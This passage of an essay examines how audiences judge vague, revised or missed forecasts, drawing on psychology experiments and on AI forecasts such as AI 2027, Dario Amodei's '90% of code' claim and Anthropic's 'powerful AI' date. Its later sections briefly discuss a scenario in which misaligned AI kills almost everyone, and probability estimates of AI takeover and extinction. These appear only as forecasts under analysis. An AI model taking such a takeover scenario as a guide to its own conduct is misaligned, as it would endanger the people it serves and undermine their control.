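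The word "can" also makes a forecast's upper limit less clear. Students who knew that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm usually filled in 40 cm as the "most likely" rise and 60 cm as the rise that "can" happen. When they heard that the lake had risen by 70 cm, more than the experts' range allowed, they still rated the "can" forecast as fairly accurate. When the rise was 40 cm, they preferred the "most likely" forecast but did not treat the "can" forecast as wrong. Listeners may likewise rarely count a forecast of what AI "can" do by some date as a miss.

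Teigen and colleagues don't call these judgments irrational. Researchers also check whether outcomes fall inside or outside someone's ranges when they measure calibration, but they do so over many forecasts, whereas the participants judged a single outcome.

People do not always favour wide ranges after the event. Teigen and colleagues cite an older experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, who told people that the air distance from Chicago to New York was 713 miles and asked which of two estimates they preferred. Ninety per cent chose "730 to 780 miles", which is wrong, over "700 to 1,500 miles", which is correct but too wide to be much use. Because participants were asked which estimate they preferred, not which was correct, a vague forecaster may avoid being called wrong while people still prefer a more precise forecast.

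### When the wording matches the outcome

Before a football game between universities A and B, "A has a 70% chance of winning" and "B has a 30% chance of winning" are the same forecast. If B wins, both have a Brier score of 0.49. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others’ predictions*, showed each participant one of the two versions and then reported that B had won. Among participants who had read that A had a 70% chance, 52% said the prediction was wrong, compared with 21% of those who had read that B had a 30% chance.

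Yeung ran seven experiments on this effect. Students in Beijing read about basketball instead and also rated the matching version as more accurate, but the share who called the prediction wrong did not differ reliably between the two versions. Nearly half of that sample had failed an attention check, which left only 75 people. The effect persisted when Yeung asked whether the prediction was "right" instead of "wrong", and when he worded an election forecast in four equivalent ways.

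One experiment concerned a student vote on bus passes and covered both possible results. The table gives people's first accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Forecast | The proposal passed | The proposal failed |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance that it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance that it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

Participants rated the 70% version high or low depending on the result, but gave the 30% version middling ratings either way. This is a problem for anyone who warns of an unlikely disaster. If someone says there is "a 30% chance of catastrophe" and none follows, the wording doesn't match what happened. Someone with the same opinion who says there is "a 70% chance that we'll be fine" will probably look more accurate. If the disaster does happen, the person who gave it a 30% chance may get less credit than she expects.

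The wording can even make a worse forecast look better. Yeung asked 85 people to compare two analysts' predictions about whether a company would sell shares to the public. It did not. One analyst had given an 80% chance that it would, and the other a 15% chance that it would not. The first analyst was slightly closer to the truth, having left a 20% chance for what happened, but 66% of participants thought the other had made the better predictions. People with weaker number skills were more likely to make this choice. The preference was strong when people read the 15% analyst first and absent when they read that analyst second.

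Participants seem to have understood the arithmetic. In the last experiment, Yeung showed people both wordings of an election forecast, and 74% agreed that they were logically the same. When asked to re-rate the version they had read first, 58% kept their original rating. The gap between the groups' ratings shrank from about 1.2 points to 0.7.

One defence of the participants is that a speaker's choice of words carries information. Someone who mentions B's chances when A is the favourite may be hinting that B is worth watching, and if B wins, the hint was a good one. Yeung acknowledges this line of argument, which comes from the psychologist Craig McKenzie and colleagues, but still thinks it is a problem that people rate two forecasts differently after agreeing that they are the same.

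### Forecasts heard as advice

Experiments on words and numbers suggest that listeners pick up such hints and judge forecasters by them. The psychologists Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark found that when an unlikely event happened, forecasters who had given it a "20%" chance kept more credibility than those who had called it "unlikely". But they tested only forecasts that turned out badly, so their result doesn't show that forecasters should always use numbers.

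*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested reactions both when the forecast event happened and when it did not. Participants imagined a financial adviser telling them that a company's stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. In the story, they followed the forecast and did not invest. If the stock rose anyway, they found the adviser who had given the number more credible, which matches what Jenkins and her colleagues found. If it fell, they preferred the adviser who had said "unlikely". When the adviser had said "likely" or "about a 70% chance", the choice between word and number made no difference. A second experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75%, gave the same pattern.

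Collins and Mandel argue that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "about a 20% chance" is ambiguous because it still draws attention to the stock going up. An adviser who seems to give clear advice gains more credibility when it turns out well and loses more when it doesn't. In the second experiment, credibility depended strongly on whether the advice people thought they had heard turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel had accounted for this, the forecast's numerical error made practically no difference to the adviser's credibility, or even to how accurate people said the forecast was.

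Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing people reinterpreting a forecast as something else. The adviser gave a probability and never told anyone what to do, yet participants judged the forecast as if it were a recommendation. The set-up encouraged this, however, because the story said that they had acted on the forecast and gained or lost money as a result, and one of the three credibility questions asked how much credit or blame the adviser deserved. People with no money at stake might have paid more attention to the probability.

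Numbers did convey the probability more clearly than words. When participants in the second experiment were asked to translate "unlikely" into a percentage, their answers varied widely and averaged 48%. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for forecasts and giving their reasons when they offer advice.

### False alarms

A warning usually combines a forecast with advice, and people may stop acting on it after several false alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the task in detail, with 354 students in the analysis. Salting cost $1,000 of play money.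 Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

In LeClerc's experiment, a computer program advised students when to salt roads. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program advised salting. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The missed freezes in the table are calculated from the other counts, and trust is rated on a scale from 1 to 6.

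| Program advises salt from | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a freeze | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but by less than half a point. Students gave their highest average trust to the program that warned only at a 40% chance or higher, even though following its advice exactly would have cost $70,000 over the 60 nights, against $55,000 for the program with a 20% threshold. But they followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as some meteorologists had suggested to protect the credibility of warnings, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

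Telling students the chance of a freeze along with the advice worked better. Across all four settings, it raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and made students more likely to follow the advice. The expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,052 a night to $1,002, compared with $920 if they had followed the 20% rule perfectly. These gains were moderate, but they did not require missing more freezes, as cutting false alarms did. In an earlier version of the task, without probabilities, students followed the program for an average of only three nights before giving up on it, and explaining how it worked did not help.

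All four versions of the program gave false alarms more than half the time, so the experiment does not show what happens when false alarms are rare or almost universal. The almost universal case matters for warnings of catastrophe, because most warnings of a 10% risk should turn out to be false alarms.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the effects of probabilities and advice separately and together. Participants played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. Some people saw the exact chance each time, some saw only a recommendation ("take the risk" or "take the cost"), some saw both and some saw neither. Protection cost half of the players 75 tokens, so their sensible default was to take the risk, and a forecast was most useful when the chance of a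 loss rose above 75% and they needed to buy protection instead. For the other half, protection cost 25 tokens, so the default was to buy it.

The recommendation alone worked slightly better than the probability alone when the advice was to stick to the default. People who saw only the recommendation stuck to the default 86% or 87% of the time, depending on the cost of protection, compared with 81% or 78% for people who saw only the probability. When the forecast called for departing from the default, the probability alone worked much better.

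| Information shown | Departed from the default when they should (protection cost 75) | Same (protection cost 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 28% |
| Recommendation only | 62% | 68% |
| Probability only | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

False alarms explain part of the gap. Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it implied turned out to be wrong. Their estimates imply that each earlier false alarm cut the odds that players would follow a recommendation to depart from the default by about 5% if they could see the probability, and by about 9% if they saw only the recommendation. False alarms did not stop players from following forecasts that agreed with the default. Players who lost faith in the forecasts seem to have gone back to what they would have done without them.

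Stating a probability therefore reduced the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. People partly judged a 75% forecast as if it had been a 100% forecast. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok explained to players how they had worked out the recommendation from the odds. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase the share of good decisions, so a general assurance that someone has considered the risks works much less well than giving the probability.

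People who warn about AI usually recommend a departure from the default, such as delaying a product or paying for extra safeguards. If the game's results apply to AI, false alarms damage such warnings most, and stating a probability helps them most. However, each mistake cost the players only a few cents, and nobody had a reason to mislead them.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Evidence from real disasters is harder to interpret. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. However, casualty records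 do not show whether the people who died had heard a warning and ignored it.

Surveys that have examined that step directly have produced conflicting results. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but that respondents' impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county.

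In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such harm in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they sheltered. Here too, people's beliefs about the rate did not follow the real one.

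If residents don't know how often their warnings fail, they can hardly be tracking errors as the students did in the road-salting task. Those students made 60 decisions in one sitting and saw the temperature after each. A household may go months between tornado warnings, and the storm behind a "false alarm" may have been frightening enough to make the warning seem justified. People may also become slower to react without being able to say why, which would reconcile the casualty figures with the surveys' finding that people misjudge how often warnings fail. None of these studies can rule out that places with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

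Studies of hurricanes are also mixed. LeClerc's review notes that past false alarms are often a factor in residents' decisions to stay, but that most people who have evacuated unnecessarily say they would do so again. Some residents object less to false alarms than to official warnings that ignore their circumstances. Overall, the field evidence supports a cry-wolf effect in some places and on some measures, but not the common fear that a few false alarms will make people stop listening.

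### Changing a forecast

Forecasters also worry that changing their minds will lose them trust. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of a historic windstorm on the coming Saturday. By late Friday the chance of extreme winds was falling, but they did not immediately tone down the public forecast. The storm was ordinary, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) recount the episode in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* and suggest that the forecasters may have put trust at risk by trying to preserve it through consistency.

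In one set of experiments, students advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each student saw a forecast on Monday for Wednesday's snow and another on Tuesday, then made a choice and learned how much snow had fallen. The Tuesday forecast either repeated Monday's or differed from it by an inch or two. It was also either exactly right or two inches off, and the wrong forecasts were always on the wrong side of the six inches at which schools should close. In the first experiment, with 363 students in the analysis, average trust on a six-point scale was 3.21 for consistent forecasts and 3.07 for revised ones, compared with 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. An error therefore lowered trust about three times as much as a revision. When the forecast was wrong, revising it made no significant difference to trust.

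The comparison is not quite even, because the revisions averaged 1.5 inches and the errors 2. Burgeno and Joslyn also set the amounts artificially, so that half of all forecasts changed and half were wrong. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) addressed this with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts based on historical records. Errors again lowered trust, but less so when the forecasts gave the probability of heavy snow. Revisions now *raised* trust, the opposite of what Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted. They suggest that a change may have alerted students to the uncertainty and led them to decide more cautiously.

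One surprising result is not enough to conclude that people reward revisions. Still, the two papers do not support the idea that a forecaster should stick to an outdated forecast to look reliable. They also suggest that probabilities must match how often the event happens if they are to increase trust. In the first experiment of 2020, heavy snow fell half the time whether the forecast had said 30% or 60%, and adding these probabilities did not increase trust.

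Burgeno and Joslyn measured only what they call calculative trust, which is confidence in the quality of the information, and not relational trust, which depends on what people think of the forecaster's intentions and goals. People have little reason to suspect that a snow forecaster raised a prediction from four inches to six to please investors. But when *AI 2027* changes its dates, or a company changes the date of its own product, critics can suspect a motive, so a revision that looks honest in the snow task may look like an excuse.

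### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge failed forecasts about AI. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on forecasts of floods, ball games and snowfall, in which participants usually had little or nothing at stake. Most of the forecasters were neutral and could not affect the outcome. Participants learned the result within minutes. In the road-salting, token and snow tasks they saw dozens of results from the same kind of forecast, whereas someone who predicts when AI will automate most office work makes perhaps one such forecast in a career.

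None of the experiments compared a forecast with a promise, either. A direct test would give everyone the same missed date but vary the original statement. Some participants would read that a company had given X a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2027, others that it was aiming for X by then, and others that it had promised X to its customers. Another group would read the 70% forecast from an outsider with no control over the result. Participants could then say whether the speaker had been wrong, been unlucky or broken its word. If many people chose "broken its word" for the company's 70% forecast but few did for the outsider's, that would suggest that control over the outcome, and not the missed date alone, leads people to treat a forecast as a promise.

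## AI timelines, capability predictions and estimates of catastrophic risk

Journalists, officials and other forecasters have judged many AI forecasts since 2025. They have often disagreed as much about what the forecaster said as about what happened afterwards.

### A story with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop over the following years. AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they take over the coding at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They then speed up AI research itself, with each generation helping to build the next, and by the end of 2027 they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China with AI whose goals differ from those of its makers, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.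 In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the story on 3 April 2025. He and his colleagues called it their "best guess" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but they also said it showed only one of many possible futures. It was therefore both a forecast and a scenario, and readers had to work out which parts were which.

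Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), why the scenario mixes likely and unlikely events. For the big questions, such as when AI would automate research, the team chose roughly what it thought most likely. It then added details it knew were improbable, such as a particular set of goals for the AI to which it assigned a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event for each month would have produced a scenario with too few drastic events. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

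Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the AI 2027 story to make it more readable, explained its dates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the day it was published. His post, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 in the story because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

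### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since changed their dates several times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds the later updates. The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half they reported.

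| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the whole team) | |

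Part of the move to later dates in 2025 came from correcting mistakes. Outside critics found errors in the model behind the forecasts, and Lifland moved his median back by two years after correcting them and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Coding agents then improved faster than the AI Futures Project team had expected. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how quickly this doubles from five and a half months to four and four and a half months respectively. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that their dates had become slightly earlier again.

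The largest revision came after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their model with the fastest progress, the probability of reaching that speedup by November had been under 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

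Some movement in a forecast is unavoidable, even if so many revisions can look like indecision. Take the forecaster from the first section, who gave X a 20% chance in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, so that her median fell in 2030. Suppose 2027 passes without X and she learns nothing else. She has to spread the lost 20% proportionally over the remaining possibilities, which raises 2028 to 20%, 2029 to 15% and 2030 to about 11%. These add up to only 46%, so her median moves beyond 2030. A journalist could truthfully report that she had "delayed" her forecast, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

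A long run of revisions in the same direction is more worrying, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their timelines later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Both runs are too short to show much, but the two forecasters may have been slow to respond to the evidence each time.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. The AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and some of its members had assumed one and some the other. It now forecasts only what the dates would be if development went as fast as is technically possible. This makes the dates more like a scenario, and if a government halted AI research in 2027, they would go untested. The team was right to add the condition before the date arrived,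 because people would reasonably have taken it for an excuse afterwards.

### The old mode and the new median

In January 2026, news outlets reported that the team had pushed back its dates. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's reprint said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc., a business magazine, said an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. According to TechCentral.ie, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

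The AI Futures Project replied that several of these articles compared its old mode with numbers that were closer to its new medians. Someone who reads "2027" and then "2034" will conclude that the forecast slipped by seven years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half. Some journalists had also attributed numbers to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's later estimates, which the project's website displayed by default. Others had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Inc. also had the wrong event, because the extinction in the story happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

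The team accepted some of the blame, conceding that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's numbers first. On 22 November 2025, before the January articles, it had added a note to the top of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. For more than seven months before that, readers had to look elsewhere for the medians, for example on Alexander's blog.

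Some critics thought the title invited the misreading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, said he had shaken his head at it when it came out. In his view, the team had sacrificed the credibility it would have in 2027 "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", for a short-term gain and at the expense of more cooperative people. He did not object at the time because he didn't expect objecting to make a difference.

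Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. The team had polled its members on the title, and Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Looking back, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement. Others in the discussion defended the published title because it attracted attention and summed up the plot. One argued that if AI still looked like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the story "AI 2029" would not have protected anyone's reputation.

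Lifland told AXRP that the title had made readers focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast. He still thought that many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon. The critics have the better case on the title, because it gave people a single year, and in the flood experiments people judged a single number by how far off it was. But the team did give its odds in the launch announcement.

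### Scoring the story

The fairest way to test *AI 2027* is to check its many smaller claims, most of which do not depend on what happens in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In August, with more data, the team raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

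The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, the measure that matters most to the plot, was then only 17% of what it had predicted. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded what the story predicted. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research as much as the story had predicted it would five months later.

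The team also listed predictions that had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, as it does in the story in mid-2026, and leading American companies were less secure against hackers and disgruntled employees than the story's OpenBrain. The team's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, although it was unsure whether it had chosen a good survey to measure this. None of these errors made headlines like those about the team's later date for an AI catastrophe.

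### "90% of the code"

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

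Three days after Amodei's forecast, Fore (2025) wrote in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption attributed to Amodei the claim that AI would be writing all code within a year. The article dropped Amodei's "I think" and "may", and broadened "the code" to all the code in the world.

Six months later, the technology site Futurism judged that the forecast had failed. The passage reproduced in The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?* treats AI writing 90% of code within six months as Amodei's worst case, and says he thought AI could write essentially all code in three months, when he had said twelve. In October, an NPR report, carried by Michigan Public as *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), presented his forecast alongside doubts from working software engineers. The technology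 publication The Information also counted the forecast as a miss, in Palazzolo and Drew's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*.

Amodei disputed that his forecast had missed. In September he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought he was wrong only because Anthropic had not dismissed 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

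In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked this claim using public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI had written about half of the lines that Anthropic was merging into its shared code, and that a minority of teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts were also counted, the company-wide figure might be closer to 90% than to 50%. He judged that the forecast had probably failed, even when read charitably as applying only to Anthropic, but he was more troubled that Amodei had not plainly admitted this.

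In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created its coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company (Fortune, 2026). In March the technology blogger John Gruber returned to Amodei's forecast on its first anniversary. He had put the date in his calendar, expecting to laugh at the forecast. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that his main fault was stating it too simply.

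| Whose code, and how counted | 90% by September 2025? | By January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Everything written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps | Yes |
| Code merged across Anthropic | No, about half | Yes |
| All professional software everywhere | No | Not established |

Amodei could defend his forecast with the first row of this table, and his critics could attack it with the last, without either side lying, because nobody had agreed beforehand which row would count. The critics have the stronger claim under the ordinary meaning of "the code", since an audience in New York had no reason to think he was talking about one company's teams.

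Amodei's forecast was about four months late for merged code at Anthropic. A forecast is late if the event happens soon after the stated date, and wrong if it doesn't or if the forecaster's reasons for expecting it turn out to be mistaken. A Brier score for a single date doesn't distinguish late forecasts from wrong ones. Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's words as a probability of about 65% within six months, so a miss scores about 0.42 whether the event happens four months or forty years after the deadline.

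Asking forecasters about more than one date helps distinguish being late from being wrong. Suppose Amodei had also given 90% for a year, while a sceptic had given 10% for six months and 20% for a year. For merged code at Anthropic, the sceptic has the better score at six months, 0.01 against 0.42, but Amodei has the better score at a year, 0.01 against 0.64. Averaged over both dates, Amodei scores about 0.22 and the sceptic about 0.33, so Amodei is penalised less for being late than the sceptic is for being wrong.

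Greenblatt thought his forecast had scored a little over one "bit" better than Amodei's, meaning it had given the miss about twice the probability. He also worried that his post would discourage company leaders from making specific forecasts, and promised to make an effort to praise those who did. The share of code written by AI may not have deserved so much argument, since he guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

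### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic has made a much bigger forecast, and its deadline has not yet arrived. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for an AI plan, the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Anthropic often compares them to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

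Anthropic was inconsistent about how confident it was, and the company itself, not a headline writer, turned a possibility into an expectation. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic's blog post attributed the expectation to an essay by Amodei. But the essay says only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The document Anthropic sent to the White House also says "could".

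Greenblatt supplied the resolution criteria Anthropic had left out. He would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most other scientific work that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and in late 2025 he gave his own as about 6%. These probabilities determine how much the result should change the relative trust of someone who initially trusts Anthropic and Greenblatt equally.

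| Outcome | Probability if Anthropic is right | Probability if Greenblatt is right | Likelihood ratio | New trust in the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives in time | 50% | 6% | About 8 to 1 for Anthropic | 89% |
| It does not | 50% | 94% | About 1.9 to 1 for Greenblatt | 65% |

By these numbers, if the date passes without powerful AI, that will be only weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast, because a company that says 50% expects to miss half the time. Many people will still say that Anthropic has been refuted. If powerful AI does arrive, that will be much stronger evidence against Greenblatt's forecast. And if Anthropic meant "could", with a probability of perhaps 25%, a miss would favour his forecast over Anthropic's by only 1.25 to 1. Because its wording is vague, Anthropic is harder to criticise for a miss, but it would also deserve less credit for a success.

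Greenblatt also worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. AI would make the company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would do almost all of their work by December. But he expected them to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

Estimates of the real speed-up vary. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, on average. Kokotajlo, who suspected that they were overestimating, put the factor at about two in August. METR's November report concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which is harder to raise because engineering is only part of research. In 2025 Greenblatt had written that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. METR's figures imply that AI has already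 made progress about 70% faster. If both are right, the speed-up is well above what he expected for 2026.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's forecast is unresolved. Greenblatt's 6% looks too low, but Anthropic's date still looks early. Lifland and colleagues give AI that can automate all office work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, though that period includes several months after Anthropic's deadline. Powerful AI in October 2027 would count as a miss, but it would be far closer to Anthropic's forecast than to what most of the company's critics believed.

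OpenAI worded a similar announcement differently. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company aimed to have automated AI research by March 2028, called this one of its "internal goals", and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Greenblatt could not tell how much of this was a forecast and how much was an ambition. OpenAI can say that it only had a goal if it misses the date, although people will probably remember the statement as a forecast if it succeeds.

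### Probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check because the people who make them hope they never come true. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He also judged that current models posed little risk.

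If the estimated risk of catastrophe over ten years is exactly 10%, and the risk is the same every year, then the yearly risk h satisfies (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes h about 1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then 0.9 to the power of 0.3, or about 97%. A sceptic who thinks there is no risk puts that chance at 100%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so an observer who began evenly split between the two views should move less than one percentage point towards the sceptic's. Even a full decade without a catastrophe should move her by less than three points.

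The true evidence is probably even weaker, because Hubinger is worried about future models, so most of the risk should fall in later years. If all of it fell in the second half of the decade, three years without a catastrophe would be equally likely on his view and the sceptic's, and so would not be evidence for either. Critics who point out in 2029 that everyone is still alive will not have shown that he was wrong, but he could not use those years to show that he had been right to worry either.

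Estimates by different people may also refer to different events. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI would take over the world within ten years. An AI could take over without killing everyone. Lifland said on AXRP that he thought such an AI was less than 50% likely to kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. A 20% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of extinction after it give a 10% chance of extinction. A journalist who contrasted "20%" with "10%" in a headline would be reporting a disagreement between two people who might hold the same view.

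Since people can learn so little from the final outcome, it helps to break an estimate into parts. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that AI far better than humans arrives within the decade, a 30% chance that humans then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that they die as a result. Multiplied together, these give about 10%. Critics can then use evidence about the pace of progress to assess the first number, and tests of whether models follow their makers' intentions to assess the second. "Above 10%" by itself gives them nothing to examine, and it cannot receive a Brier score because it has no upper limit.

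### Missed dates as a political argument

In August 2025, before the forecast dates had passed, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that their proponents had predicted that one model would improve itself and race away towards superintelligence, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well.

Sacks's verdict on *AI 2027* came too early. In the scenario, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in August 2025, self-improvement begins in 2027, and OpenBrain's competitors are only three to nine months behind. His observations that summer were about as likely if the scenario was right as if it was wrong, so they were hardly evidence either way. They were stronger evidence against older warnings that a single AI would leap ahead overnight.

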